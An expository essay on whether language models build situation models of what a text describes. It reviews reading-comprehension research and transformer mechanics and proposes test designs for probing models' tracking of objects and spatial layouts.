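# Do Language Models Build Situation Models or Only Represent the Text?

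## What a situation model is, and how a language model reads

A situation model is a representation of what a text describes, rather than of the text itself. For example, any competent reader of "The box held a key and nothing else. Anna took the key out" knows that the box is now empty, even though the word "empty" does not appear and neither sentence describes the box after Anna takes the key. Psychologists of reading explain this by supposing that the reader keeps a small model of the box, the key and Anna, and updates it on reading that Anna took the key out.

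Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, also answer easy questions of this kind correctly. They learn by predicting text, and they could arrive at "empty" in more than one way. A model might keep an internal record of the box and its contents and update it as the text goes on. Or it might represent only the sentences, and produce "empty" because that word often follows sentences about someone taking the only thing out of a container. Researchers want to know which of these happens, in which models and for what kinds of text, and the answer may well be a mixture.

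### Three levels of representation

Zwaan and Radvansky's *Situation Models in Language Comprehension and Memory* (1998) reports that until the early 1980s, most cognitive psychologists thought that readers understood a text by building and retrieving a mental representation of it. In the theory from that period presented in Kintsch and van Dijk's *Toward a Model of Text Comprehension and Production* (1978), the reader forms a coherent network of the text's meanings, within the limits of working memory, and then reduces it to a gist. Two books published in 1983 changed the field, one by Philip Johnson-Laird and the other by Teun van Dijk and Walter Kintsch, who introduced the term "situation model". By their definition, as cited by the psychologist Morton Ann Gernsbacher, a situation model represents the people in a text, what they do and what happens, and more broadly the whole situation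 that the text concerns. Both books still held that readers represent the text along with the situation.

The scheme that came out of this work has three levels, and the story of the key passes through all of them.

The surface form is the exact words and syntax. "Anna took the key out" and "Anna took out the key" differ only in surface form.

The textbase is the set of propositions that the text states, along with the links the text supplies between them. A psychologist might write the story as HOLD (box, key), HOLD-NOTHING-ELSE (box) and TAKE-OUT (Anna, key). The key appears in the first and last propositions, which links the sentences. The second sentence leaves out what Anna took the key out of. Graesser and Zwaan allow the textbase to include a few inferences that a text needs to be coherent, so "out of the box" can still count as part of it.

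The situation model represents Anna, a box and a key, and how they are arranged before and after Anna removes the key. It also includes the fact that the box is then empty, the likely guess that the key is in Anna's hand, and perhaps the guess that the box had a lid.

In *Comprehension*, Kintsch and Rawson analyze a harder example, two sentences from a lesson on the heart. According to the lesson, blood can flow from the atria (the upper chambers) into the ventricles (the lower ones) because there are openings in the walls between them. These openings are called "valves" because they open in one direction, like trapdoors, to let blood through. Kintsch and Rawson break this into nine propositions. For example, the sixth is that the valves open in one direction, the seventh compares the sixth to trapdoors, and the eighth is that the purpose of the sixth is to let blood through. Their situation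 model for the sentences is a diagram of a heart in two halves, each with an upper chamber, a valve and a lower chamber. Most of the diagram is not in the sentences, so the reader has to supply it from prior knowledge or from earlier in the lesson.

They also describe a reader who builds only a textbase. Such a reader could recite the passage and say that it was about valves, but could not draw correct inferences about how the heart works. Sceptics suspect something similar of language models. This suggests that a useful test should require more than reciting a text or identifying its topic, since a textbase is enough to explain both abilities.

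Kintsch and Rawson use the word "levels" for kinds of information, and do not claim that a reader stores each kind in a separate representation. A language model may hold several kinds in the same representation, so researchers who find the wording of a sentence in some part of the network have not ruled out that the same part also carries facts about the situation.

### Mental models and schemas

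Johnson-Laird called the representation of a described situation a "mental model". Kaup, Kelter and Habel (1999), in *Taking the Functional Aspect of Mental Models as a Starting Point*, note that psychologists now often use "mental model" and "situation model" as synonyms, though the terms have different theoretical roots. Van Dijk and Kintsch wanted to explain how people understand and remember discourse. Johnson-Laird wanted to explain reasoning as well as comprehension, and the rival to his theory was "mental logic", the view that people extract the logical form of sentences and apply formal rules to it.

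An example in Johnson-Laird (2010), *Mental models and human reasoning*, shows where the two accounts part. Take five objects: A is left of B, which is left of C, while D is in front of A and E in front of C. How does D stand to E? Someone with a mental logic must first derive that A is to the left of C, and then apply further rules about two dimensions. Someone with a mental model lays the objects out and looks:

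```
A   B   C
D       E
```

D is to the left of E. Now put E in front of B instead. The first derivation is no longer necessary, so on the mental-logic account the problem should become easier, but experiments have found no reliable difference. What does make such problems much harder is a description that fits two different layouts. Both results make sense if people reason from a layout. In Johnson-Laird's terms a mental model is "iconic", meaning that its parts stand in relations that correspond to those between the things it represents, and this is why a relation that nobody stated can be read off it. (It need not be a visual image. Congenitally blind people have spatial models as well.)

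Readers also add things to their models that do not follow from the text. In *Logical Thinking*, an earlier chapter, Johnson-Laird (1985) imagines a newspaper report that describes a fault in a signalling circuit and then says that "the crash" led to ten deaths among the passengers. Almost everybody infers that the passengers died in the crash. But the report could go on to say that the authorities arrested them afterwards and shot them as spies. The inference is quick, automatic and logically invalid, and readers drop it if they find something in the text that contradicts it. The conclusion that the box is empty is much safer, given that nobody has put anything else in. A test of situation models can use either sort of inference, but a failure to draw the riskier sort is less informative, because a careful reader might also decline to draw it.

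Kaup and colleagues identify two functions that situation models serve in the theory. The first is reference. In a passage that Zwaan and Radvansky use, "Lamar Alexander", "the former Tennessee governor", "he" and "a moderate candidate with new ideas" all refer to one man, and the reader needs a single mental representation of him to connect all four expressions. The second is truth. To judge whether a statement is true of the story or of the world, a reader must compare it with a representation of how things are, which a list of sentence meanings does not provide.

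Kaup and colleagues use these functions to derive a weaker reading of the theory than the usual one. On this reading, a mental model can leave details open and need not change constantly as the text proceeds. A reader might revise one of its properties only to interpret a pronoun or answer a question. Zwaan and Radvansky found no strong evidence that readers spontaneously keep track of locations, although readers can do so when asked. People do not seem to have a complete and continually updated picture of the scene, so it would be unfair to expect one from a language model.

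A schema, unlike a situation model, is general knowledge of a type of situation. For example, Roger Schank and Robert Abelson's restaurant script lists the people, props and sequence of actions that one expects in any restaurant visit. A situation model represents a particular visit, such as Zwaan and Radvansky's example of lunch with K. at Chez Pierre on 14 October 1997. Readers use schemas to build situation models. A language model with an excellent restaurant schema but no situation model of the particular lunch would still answer most questions about it correctly, because most lunches go as expected. It would go wrong where the story departs from the script, for instance if K. paid before ordering.

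### Following a story event by event

A text's sentences can be connected without describing a single situation. Zwaan and Radvansky illustrate this with a text by Jerry Samet and Roger Schank that begins "In a little Danish town, two fishmongers exchanged blows." Anders, the stronger of the two, has a cousin in prison and is twice the cousin's age. Anders was living in Italy at the time of the first conviction. His wife has lost her bathing cap, and her car is at this moment double-parked. Each sentence in the text shares a person with the one before it, so a reader can build a well-connected textbase. The text still makes no sense as a story, because these details don't belong to one situation. A program that only connected repeated mentions of Anders would have no basis for flagging the text as odd.

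The event-indexing model, which Zwaan, Mark Langston and Arthur Graesser proposed in 1995, helps clarify what the fishmongers lack. It holds that readers build a situation model out of events and index each event on five dimensions: time, space, causation, motivation and protagonist. Research on the protagonist dimension covers objects as well as characters. The more indexes an event shares with what the reader has already built, the easier it is to integrate.

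Zwaan and Radvansky also distinguish three states of the model. The current model is the one a person builds while reading the clause at moment *t*ₙ. The integrated model combines the models from *t*₁ to *t*ₙ₋₁. The complete model is what remains in long-term memory after the person finishes the text. Updating means incorporating the current model into the integrated one.

Their example is a story about a man called Peter, who takes an elevator to the fifth floor to talk to his professor. He is anxious to hear what the professor thought of his draft. He walks to the office and knocks, and the professor looks up from his work.

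From the first sentence, the reader sets up a mental stand-in for a male person named Peter, who is riding an elevator for a reason not yet known. The reader also infers that Peter is in a building and, from the past tense, that the events happened before they were narrated. This becomes the integrated model when the reader moves on to the second sentence. There the reader looks for a male person to match "He", and Peter is the only one available. "Went to talk" suggests a goal. Because the tense does not shift and no phrase signals a new place, the reader assumes the same stretch of time and the same region of space. The reader also sets up a stand-in for the professor and probably concludes that Peter is a student. The reader then updates the integrated model by attaching the goal to Peter and connecting the visit with the elevator ride. Later the reader infers that the professor looks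 up because Peter knocked, a causal link the text never states.

The dimensions can change independently. Suppose the knock were followed by a paragraph about Peter's struggles with the paper the week before. The knock would still be the latest event in the story, and the reader would keep it ready to connect to the next one. Or suppose Peter ran into a fellow student outside the elevator and stopped to chat. His goal of seeing the professor would stay active through the conversation because he had not yet reached it. In both cases, the order of the sentences is a poor guide to what matters next, so tracking only the text would mislead the reader.

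Psychologists disagree on how readers update a situation model. Readers may amend the model piece by piece as each dimension changes, or drop it at the boundary between two events and start a new one. Hoeben Mannaert and Dijkstra review the evidence in *Situation model updating in young and older adults* and conclude that readers do both.

### How a language model processes a text

A language model assigns probabilities to text. It works in tokens, which are frequent strings of characters and often do not coincide with words: Kiegeland, Snæbjarnarson and colleagues (2026), in *On the Proper Treatment of Units in Surprisal Theory*, give the example of "don't", which the early model GPT-2 splits into "don" and "'t". The probability that a text begins with a certain string of tokens is a product, in which each factor is the probability of one token given all those before it:

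*p*(*x*₁, …, *x*ₜ) = *p*(*x*₁) × *p*(*x*₂ | *x*₁) × … × *p*(*x*ₜ | *x*₁, …, *x*ₜ₋₁)

Most current language models are transformers. A transformer turns each token into a vector, a long list of numbers, and passes these vectors through a stack of layers. The vector for one token at one layer is a hidden state. *A Practical Review of Mechanistic Interpretability for Transformer-Based Language Models* (2024) gives the basic update, here for token *i* at layer *l*:

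*h*(*i*, *l*) = *h*(*i*, *l* − 1) + *a*(*i*, *l*) + *f*(*i*, *l*)

The new hidden state is the old one plus two terms, *f* and *a*. The term *f* comes from a feed-forward network, which works on each position separately. The term *a* comes from attention, the only step that moves information between positions. An attention head computes a "query" vector from the hidden state at the current position and compares it with a "key" vector for each position it can attend to. The better the match, the more of that position's "value" vector the head adds. Each layer runs many heads in parallel. *A Geometric Perspective on Next-Token Prediction in Large Language Models* (2026) describes the whole process as a stream at each position, to which each layer adds an increment. After the last layer, a matrix converts the hidden state into a score for every token in the vocabulary, and the softmax function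 converts these scores into probabilities for the next token (*A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, 2024).

Each position can draw only on itself and earlier positions, so in the story of the key, the hidden states for the word "box" in the first sentence are the same whether Anna later takes the key out or leaves it there. If a language model records that the box is empty, that record has to be at a later token, such as "out", the full stop, or the next mention of the box. The model may also form no such record until a question arrives, and work out the answer then. This would resemble the on-demand updating that Kaup and colleagues allow for in human readers, so a researcher who doesn't find "empty" at the end of the story has not yet shown that the model lacks a situation model.

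Researchers often measure how unexpected a word is to a language model by its surprisal, the negative logarithm of the probability the model assigns to the word in its context. Using base 2, a word with probability 1/2 has a surprisal of 1 bit, and a word with probability 1/1024 has a surprisal of 10 bits. The surprisal of a word made up of several tokens is the sum of the tokens' surprisals, although Kiegeland and colleagues warn that spaces and punctuation make word boundaries less clear than this suggests, and that studies handle them in different ways. After the story of the key, one could compare the surprisal of "empty" and "full" as continuations of "The box is now". If a model tracks the contents of the box, "full" should have a much higher surprisal, but the same should be true if the model has only learned which words go together. Much of the design of later experiments aims to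 separate these two explanations.

Psychologists also use surprisal to predict how long people take to read a word, but the evidence is against treating a good language model as a stand-in for a human reader. Although early work found that better models predicted reading time better, *N-gram-like Language Models Predict Naturalistic Reading Time Best* (2026) reports that surprisal captures less of the effect of word probability on reading time as models become larger and more powerful. Byung-Doh Oh and colleagues suggested in 2024 that this happens because large models predict rare words too well, having learned associations that no human reader has. *A Systematic Analysis of the Predictive Power of LM Surprisal in Reading Chinese* (2026) reviews this explanation.

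Pretraining adjusts the model's parameters to lower its average surprisal, the negative log probability of the next token, over trillions of tokens, as *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) explains. No term in that quantity refers to boxes or keys, and researchers have long disputed whether such training could still produce situation models. A model with only this training is called a base model. It continues whatever text it receives, so researchers test it with unfinished sentences and with surprisal. Developers train most models further to follow instructions and hold conversations, and researchers can ask these instruction-tuned models directly whether the box is empty. Many recent ones write out intermediate reasoning before they answer. If such a model writes "the box is now empty" in its reasoning, that fact becomes part of the text, and the final answer no longer depends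 on the model representing anything beyond the text.

The largest difference from a human reader lies in memory. According to Graesser and Zwaan, people in most cases retain the exact wording of only the clause they are reading. What they carry forward is meaning. A standard transformer can attend to every earlier token in its context window, the stretch of text it can process at once, and the first word is in principle as accessible as the last. (Some designs restrict part of their layers to recent text.)

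An old idea in cognitive science holds that forgetting is useful because a learner who cannot keep the words has to keep something more abstract. Thamma and Heilbron (2025), in *Human-like Fleeting Memory Improves Language Learning but Impairs Reading Time Prediction*, tested this idea on small transformers of about 14 million parameters, trained on roughly as much language as a child hears. They made attention to earlier tokens fade with distance, following the kind of power-law curve that cognitive scientists use to describe forgetting. When the decay began immediately, the models became slightly worse at predicting text. When the most recent few words stayed intact and decay began only beyond them, the models became better at prediction and on a test of grammar, but their surprisal matched human reading times less well. Forgetting may therefore help language learning, at least in very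 small models, but the study did not test whether it pushes a network towards representing situations.

A person asked where Peter went has to rely on their memory of the story, which after a few minutes contains little of the wording. An ordinary transformer doesn't have to rely on memory in this way, because it can go back to the tokens "fifth floor" and copy them. Correct answers about facts stated in the text are therefore weaker evidence of a situation model in a language model than in a person. Better evidence comes from questions that no passage answers, or for which the most obvious passage gives the wrong answer, such as "held a key" after Anna has taken the key out.

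## How experiments on readers separate the text from the situation

A reader who remembers a story's sentences and a reader who has a model of what happened would give the same answers to most questions about the story. Psychologists therefore look for cases where the text and the situation have different structures, and measure which structure better predicts the reader's memory or speed. Many such cases involve space, because a text has to describe a spatial layout one part at a time. Zwaan and Radvansky give the example of a writer who describes the objects in a room in a circle. The first and last objects may be next to each other in the room, but they are the furthest apart in the text. If thinking of the first object makes the last one easier to recall, the reader's memory reflects the layout of the room rather than the order of the text.

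### Sentences that people confuse

*Sentence memory* (Bransford, Barclay and Franks, 1972) used this design before the term "situation model" existed. In one example, people heard that three turtles were resting on a log while a fish passed "beneath them", or heard the same sentence with "beside" instead of "on". A later recognition test changed the last word from "them" to "it". People often accepted the changed sentence as one they had heard if the original said "on", but rarely if it said "beside".

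In both cases, the wording changes from "them" to "it", and the propositions change to put the fish beneath the log instead of beneath the turtles. When the turtles are on the log, a fish that swims under them is also under the log, so both sentences describe the same scene. When the turtles are beside the log, the two sentences describe different scenes. People confused the sentences when the scene was the same, which we would not expect if they remembered only the words or a list of propositions.

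*Younger and Older Adults' Use of Mental Models* (Radvansky, Gerard and colleagues, 1990) gives full figures for a test with the same logic, adapted from work by Alan Garnham. "The girl was given a complete pedicure at the podiatrist's" describes much the same event as the version ending "by the podiatrist". If someone steals the girl's handbag instead, the two endings describe very different events. Sixteen younger and sixteen older adults each heard one sentence from each of 24 such sets of four. They then did sums for up to ten minutes before a surprise test, where they had to pick the sentence they had heard from each set. When the two sentences in a pair described the same situation, younger adults chose the wrong one 38.0% of the time, compared with 18.2% when the situations differed. For older adults, the figures were 39.6% and 24.5%.

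The difference is large, but the listeners' cover task was to rate how easy each situation was to imagine, and Radvansky and colleagues concede that this may have encouraged them to build mental models. Listeners could also have relied on schemas, since anyone who knows what podiatrists do can guess who gave the pedicure. The turtle sentences avoid this problem because no one has a schema for turtles, logs and fish, but there is little recent evidence on them. A Bulgarian replication by Rachev in 2025 found no significant interaction between the type of scene and the change of wording. The one database entry that tracks replications of Bransford and colleagues lists only this attempt and classifies it as uninformative.

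### A separate estimate for each level

The turtle test shows that something beyond the text affects memory, but not how much. Schmalhofer and Glavanov (1986), in *Three Components of Understanding a Programmer's Manual*, found a way to estimate the surface form, the textbase and the situation model separately. In their second experiment, 64 students who knew nothing about the programming language LISP spent nine minutes on a 742-word manual for it. Half expected to summarize the manual afterwards, and the other half expected to write and check LISP expressions. Both groups then judged whether each test sentence had appeared word for word in the manual.

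The sentences came in four types. The examples below concern "atoms", a basic kind of LISP data.

| Test sentence | Example | What it shares with the manual | "Yes" from summary readers | "Yes" from programming readers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | PSY100 is a legal atom, that concludes with a number | Wording, propositions, situation | 72.6% | 76.0% |
| Paraphrase | PSY100 is a legal atom, which ends with a numeral | Propositions, situation | 73.2% | 63.6% |
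| New meaning, still true | PSY100 is a legal atom, which begins with a letter | Situation | 48.9% | 56.4% |
| New meaning, false | PSY.100 is a legal atom, that contains a dot | None of these | 16.5% | 16.1% |

Each type lacks one kind of match that the type above it has, so the drop in "yes" answers from one row to the next estimates what that kind of match contributes. Schmalhofer and Glavanov expressed the drop as *d*′, a measure from signal detection theory:

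*d*′ = *z*(rate of "yes" with the match) − *z*(rate of "yes" without it)

The function *z* turns a rate into a position on the standard normal curve. A *d*′ of 0 means that the match made no difference. For example, the summary readers' rates for true and false new meanings, 0.489 and 0.165, give a situational *d*′ of about 0.95. (Schmalhofer and Glavanov calculated *d*′ for each reader and then averaged, which gave 1.15.)

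Readers who expected to summarize the LISP manual scored −0.10 for wording, 0.84 for propositions and 1.15 for the situation, while those who expected to program scored 0.38, 0.25 and 1.42. The programming group therefore remembered less of what the manual stated and more of how LISP works. A single memory that was stronger in one group would not produce this pattern. Although the question was only about wording, knowledge of LISP also affected the answers. Readers accepted about half of the true sentences that had never appeared in the manual.

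One flaw is that the false sentences usually also altered the LISP expression, as with the added dot in "PSY.100". A reader could reject such a sentence by remembering the symbols, without understanding the rule. A third experiment makes this explanation less likely. Another 64 students spent about 15 minutes on an unrelated text before the test, and by then their memory for wording was very weak or gone. Eleven seconds after seeing a sentence, the programming group still accepted 55.2% of the true new meanings and only 10.6% of the false ones.

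Kintsch, Welsch and colleagues (1990), in *Sentence Memory*, report data that Susan Zimny collected with the same kind of subtraction, at delays of up to four days. Memory for wording was detectable only in the immediate test. Memory for the textbase weakened but was still detectable after four days, while memory for the situation stayed high throughout. Kintsch and colleagues caution that rates of forgetting depend on the task and the materials. Zimny's stories followed scripts, such as a trip to the movies, because researchers seldom know what situation model a text will produce and a script makes it predictable. But "Nick wanted to see a film" is plausible for any trip to the movies, so someone with a movie-going schema might accept it without remembering Nick's particular evening.

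Kintsch and colleagues also simulated the recognition test. They turned a two-sentence text about Nick into a network of 38 connected elements, let activation spread through it, and measured how much reached each test sentence. A sentence from the text scored 347, a paraphrase 300, two plausible inferences 256 and 228, and "Nick went swimming" 153. This order matches the human data, although Kintsch and colleagues chose the connection strengths by trial and error. The network had separate elements for the word "Nick", Nick in the propositions and Nick in the situation, but they regard these as one item with three sets of relations.

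### What is active during reading

People take a recognition test after they finish reading, so they might work out the situation only when they see the test sentence. Other experiments interrupt people as they read.

*Mental models contribute to foregrounding during text comprehension* (Glenberg, Meyer and Lindem, 1987) used stories in two versions, one in which an object stayed with the main character and one in which it did not. In one story, John either put on his sweatshirt before jogging or took it off. Later sentences mentioned John only by pronoun and did not mention the sweatshirt. After two of these sentences, the word "sweatshirt" appeared on its own, and readers had to say whether it had occurred in the story. They answered more slowly if John had taken the sweatshirt off, although the word was equally far back in both versions. In another experiment, readers also took longer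 to read a later sentence that referred back to the object if the character had left it behind.

Glenberg and colleagues explain this by supposing that the sweatshirt stays in the foreground of the reader's model for as long as John wears it. Another possible explanation is that stories return more often to things people put on than to things they take off, and experienced readers expect this. Zwaan and Radvansky cite evidence against a purely verbal account of such effects. Hess, Foss and Carroll found in 1995 that how quickly people name the last word of a sentence depends on how well it fits the situation so far, not only on its associations with the preceding words. But this doesn't rule out the explanation that readers have learned what stories tend to mention again, which is the obvious one to apply to a language model trained to predict the next word.

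*Mental Models in Narrative Comprehension* (Bower and Morrow, 1990) describes a series of experiments by Daniel Morrow, Gordon Bower and colleagues that controlled the situation better. In the first, 40 Stanford students memorized the plans of two buildings, each with four rooms and four objects per room, until they could reproduce both perfectly. They then read stories set in the buildings, one line at a time. After a sentence such as "Wilbur walked from the reception room into the library", the names of two objects appeared in place of the next line, and the student had to decide as fast as possible whether the objects were in the same room.

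Students answered fastest about the room Wilbur had just entered, then about the room he had left, then about other rooms in the building, and slowest about the other building. Recent mention does not explain the advantage of the room he entered, because it remained when the sentence named that room first and the room he had left last. *Spatial situation models and narrative understanding* (Rinck, Williams and colleagues, 1996) reports three experiments in which objects again became less accessible with distance.

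In a later experiment in the series, a character had to pass through room B to get from room A to room C, but the sentence describing the move mentioned only A and C. Students answered faster about objects in B than about objects in A. Memory for the text probably doesn't explain this, since the text had just mentioned A but not B. Bower and Morrow warn against generalizing from one intermediate room, and add that nobody is likely to imagine every place between Los Angeles and New York when a character flies between them.

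Readers sometimes answer questions faster about the room a character is thinking of than about the room he is in. When a character in one room thought about an activity in another, students took 2.18 seconds to answer about objects in the room he was thinking of, 2.36 seconds for the room he was in, and 2.35 seconds for a third room. A model of the story therefore has to include more than where things are. Bower and Morrow suggest that readers attend to places where something important is likely to happen.

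Readers can also rely on the text rather than the situation it describes. In a 1992 study by Glenberg and Langston, which Zwaan and Radvansky summarize, people read about four-step procedures. The two middle steps were to happen at the same time, but the text had to describe one of them first. Readers who also saw pictures of the middle steps happening together linked both equally strongly to the first and last steps. When the pictures showed the steps in sequence, readers linked the middle step described first more strongly to the first step, and the one described second more strongly to the last.

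### How much readers do unprompted

The students in the room experiments had memorized the plans and knew that questions about locations were coming. The experimenters also sometimes asked whether Wilbur was in the same room as some object, to make the students keep track of him. Wilson, Rinck and colleagues, including Bower and Morrow, found in *Mental Models and Narrative Comprehension* (1993) that without these questions about the protagonist, readers did not build the detailed models that the earlier experiments had shown.

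Bower and Morrow had already responded to the criticism that the method is artificial. They argued that nobody can find out what readers naturally understand without testing them, and that asking each person only one surprise question would be expensive and produce noisy data. This is a fair defence of the method, but it does not settle Zwaan and Radvansky's doubt about whether readers track space unprompted.

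The reader's task also affects whether they infer a character's motives. In an experiment by Murray Singer and Michael Halldorson, also summarized by Zwaan and Radvansky, people read that Terry was unhappy with either his dental health or his dental bill, and that he phoned the dentist. They then answered the question "Do dentists require appointments?" People reading normally answered faster after the dental health version, which suggests that they had inferred that Terry was calling for an appointment. When Singer and Halldorson told people to proofread the same text, the difference disappeared, which suggests that they no longer made the inference.

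Gail McKoon and Roger Ratcliff generalized from findings about how little people infer to what they called the minimalist hypothesis. *Minimal or Global Inference during Reading* (Singer, Graesser and Trabasso, 1994) describes it as the claim that the only inferences readers make automatically are those that rest on quickly available information and those that help connect neighbouring parts of the text. Readers can infer more if they have a reason to. On this view, much of the evidence for elaborate situation models comes from experiments that gave readers such a reason.

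*Minimalism versus constructionism* argues that the minimalist hypothesis is a hedged and less testable version of an older theory, and that it sets up a false choice, because connecting neighbouring sentences often requires a model of the situation. This reply has some force, since a reader of the story about Peter and his professor has to know roughly how doors and offices work to connect the knock with the professor looking up. But minimalism still seems right as a warning against concluding much when readers don't make an inference that the text did not require.

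Fernanda Ferreira and colleagues argue that comprehension is often only "good enough" for the task at hand, rather than fully accurate. After reading "While the man hunted the deer ran into the woods", many people say that the man hunted the deer. The grammar does not support this, because "the deer" is the subject of "ran" and "hunted" has no object. These readers work out that the deer ran but also keep their first misreading. So a reader who gives a wrong answer may still have built a situation model, but built it quickly and left a mistake in it.

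Recent work also complicates the idea that readers update their representation of an object as soon as a sentence changes it. Horchak and Garrido reported in 2021 that Portuguese speakers recognized a picture of a smashed tomato faster after reading about a bowling ball dropped on a tomato than after reading about a balloon. In *Representing object state change during sentence comprehension*, Hambric, Sides and colleagues (2026) did not find the effect in a preregistered English version. They also did not find it with slicing, or when they varied how easily the object squashes. It did appear in a fourth experiment when the tomato was the subject of the sentence, but a follow-up with sentences closer to the original ones did not confirm that the change of subject was the reason. English speakers surely know what a bowling ball does to a tomato, but it is unclear whether they represent the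 result vividly enough, and soon enough, to speed up their response to a picture.

### Five criteria

These experiments suggest five criteria for deciding whether a person or a language model has a situation model of a text.

1. **The representation follows the situation where the text and the situation differ.** In the turtle test, people confused sentences that described the same scene. In the room experiments, they had better access to a room that the character had passed through than to one that the text had just named.

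2. **It integrates information across sentences.** In a weak form, this only means connecting expressions that refer to the same thing. Zwaan and Radvansky describe a study in which people translated French texts where *elle* referred to something in the previous sentence that English calls "it". Fluent speakers wrote "it" 90% of the time, while less fluent ones wrote "he" or "she" 63% of the time. A textbase with the right links would be enough for that. The stronger form is to combine facts from different sentences into a relation that neither of them states.

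3. **It updates.** When Wilbur enters the library, the library takes over from the reception room as the most accessible place. After an update the old fact may remain in memory, but it should no longer count as current.

4. **It contains unstated consequences.** Readers of the LISP manual accepted true sentences that it did not contain. Given minimalism, a fair test should use consequences that are easy to draw or that the text makes necessary, and it should prevent a schema from supplying the answer.

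5. **It is used in producing answers.** The LISP readers' knowledge of the situation changed their judgements even when the question was about wording. If a researcher can find a fact somewhere in a language model but the fact has no effect on what the model writes, this criterion is not met.

Simpler mechanisms than a situation model can meet most of these criteria one at a time. A textbase can integrate sentences that share a name, a schema can supply unstated consequences, and a rule of trusting the latest mention can look like updating. The case for a situation model becomes strong when one representation meets several of the criteria for a text with an unusual outcome.

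### Which tests carry over to language models

False recognition is a poor test for a language model that has the text in view. Such a model can compare "them" with "it" and reject the changed sentence, whether or not it has a model of the pond. If it accepted the changed sentence, an error in comparing the words would explain the mistake as well as the fact that both sentences describe the same scene. Response times are not a useful measure either, because an ordinary transformer runs every token through the same layers, however hard the question is. Albrecht and O'Brien's method, which measures whether readers slow down at a contradiction, has the same problem, although surprisal can replace reading time there.

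Researchers have given language models recognition tests on text that is no longer in view. In 2024, André Duarte and colleagues introduced DE-COP, a test meant to detect whether a book was in a model's training data. It asks the model to pick a verbatim passage from the book out of a set that also contains paraphrases of it. In Schmalhofer and Glavanov's scheme, comparing originals with paraphrases measures memory for surface form. To test memory for the situation, researchers would also have to include sentences that are true of the story but don't appear in it, along with false ones.

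When a language model has the text in view, it is better to ask whether a sentence is true than whether it occurred in the text. A model that had only a textbase should accept originals and paraphrases but have no grounds for preferring true sentences with new meanings to false ones, whereas a model that represented the situation should accept originals, paraphrases and true sentences with new meanings. The text would have to describe rules invented for the test, since any current language model already knows LISP.

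The turtle sentences are too famous to use unchanged, but they can be adapted in the same way. For example, four gulls sat either on or beside a moored raft, while a seal swam beneath either "them" or "it". The question in every case is "Did the seal swim beneath the raft?"

| Text | From the textbase alone | From a situation model |
|---|---|---|
| Gulls on the raft, seal beneath it | Yes, as stated | Yes |
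| Gulls on the raft, seal beneath them | Not stated | Yes, from the layout |
| Gulls beside the raft, seal beneath it | Yes, as stated | Yes |
| Gulls beside the raft, seal beneath them | Not stated | Unsettled |

Let *y* be the logarithm of the probability that the model gives to "yes" divided by the probability that it gives to "no". For each position of the gulls, one can calculate how much the pronoun matters:

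*G*(on) = *y*(on, it) − *y*(on, them)

*G*(beside) = *y*(beside, it) − *y*(beside, them)

If the model uses only the stated propositions, *G*(beside) and *G*(on) should both be positive and about equal. If it represents the layout, *G*(beside) should still be positive, but *G*(on) should be close to zero, because when the gulls are on the raft, a seal beneath them is also beneath the raft. If the model only associates words, and "on" makes "yes" more likely, the effect raises both terms of *G*(on) and cancels out. The difference between *G*(beside) and *G*(on) is the interaction that Bransford and colleagues looked for, and it can be measured even if the model retains the exact wording.

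This design does not rule out that a model has learned a verbal rule that if one thing is beneath another, it is also beneath whatever the other rests on. Longer chains and more varied relations would make any single rule less useful, but a model could still have learned many such rules, and a large enough collection becomes hard to distinguish from a model of space.

The gulls do not move, so the sweatshirt is more useful for testing updates. In one version, John puts on his sweatshirt, takes it off again and jogs to the lake. In the other, he takes it off, puts it on again and jogs to the lake. The two texts use nearly the same words without stating where the sweatshirt ends up, but it is at the lake only in the second. An association between "sweatshirt" and "took off" is not enough to distinguish them. Relying on the last verb about clothing would be enough, so some items should have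 John put on a cap after he takes off the sweatshirt, which makes that shortcut give the wrong answer.

The model should answer these questions without writing out its reasoning first, though it may still work out each answer only when asked. People should answer the same questions, because a language model's error rate means little without theirs for comparison. If people often say that the man hunted the deer, some will also lose track of the sweatshirt.

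## Whether training on text could produce situation models

The best-known argument that training on text could not produce situation models is about meaning in general. *Climbing towards NLU* (Bender and Koller, 2020) defines form as whatever is observable in language, such as marks on a page, and meaning as a relation between a form and something outside language. The relation is a set of pairs (*e*, *i*), where *e* is an expression and *i* is a communicative intent that a speaker can use *e* to convey. Understanding an expression means getting from *e* to *i*. A model that learns only by predicting text is given *e* but never *i*, so Bender and Koller argue that it cannot learn the relation, however much text it is trained on.

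Bender and Koller illustrate their argument with an octopus. Two English speakers, A and B, live on separate desert islands and send each other messages through an undersea cable. The octopus taps the cable, learns to predict B's replies from patterns in the signals, and one day cuts the line and answers in B's place. It handles small talk well. Then A sends instructions for a coconut catapult and asks for suggestions, and the octopus can only fall back on something B often said, such as "Cool idea, great job!" Finally, a bear chases A, who asks how to make a weapon out of some sticks. The octopus has never come across a stick or a bear and has nothing useful to send. When Bender and Koller gave GPT-2 the bear question, it generated "You're not going to get away with this!"

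Bender and Koller make the same point with the programming language Java. Suppose a model trains on all the well-formed Java code on GitHub, without ever seeing a program run, and then has to give a program's output. Colleagues objected that this code includes unit tests, which state the result a piece of code should give for a particular input. They accept that a model could learn some of Java's meaning from unit tests, but only if its developers had equipped it to recognize and interpret them. This condition seems too strong. The expected result in a unit test is part of the text, so training a model to predict text already rewards it for working out that result.

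### Why prediction might require more than word patterns

Stories contain something like unit tests too, because they often state the results of earlier events. *Extending Machine Language Models toward Human-Level Language Understanding* (McClelland, Hill and colleagues, 2020) gives an example in which John puts beer in a cooler and goes off to play volleyball. Someone takes the beer out. When John comes back thirsty and opens the cooler, the reader expects to learn that the beer was "gone". If the person had taken the ice instead, the reader would expect "warm". These expectations stay the same however much text comes in between.

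Training rewards a language model for predicting words correctly. If a story says that someone took the beer, the model can predict that the beer is "gone" just by associating that word with "took the beer". This association fails if someone puts the beer back, so a model that tracks the beer should predict better across enough varied stories. But words that depend on the situation in this way are probably a small share of any text, and training may not find the better mechanism.

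Piantadosi and Hill (2022) give a more general reason for optimism in *Meaning without reference in large language models*. People's concepts produced the text, so a learner may be able to work backwards from the text to the concepts, much as physicists can infer a theory of gravity from the movements of the moon. They also cite Norman Packard and colleagues, who in 1980 reconstructed the geometry of a system with several dimensions from a record of one. The argument makes it plausible that text reveals more than it seems to, but it does not show how much a language model recovers.

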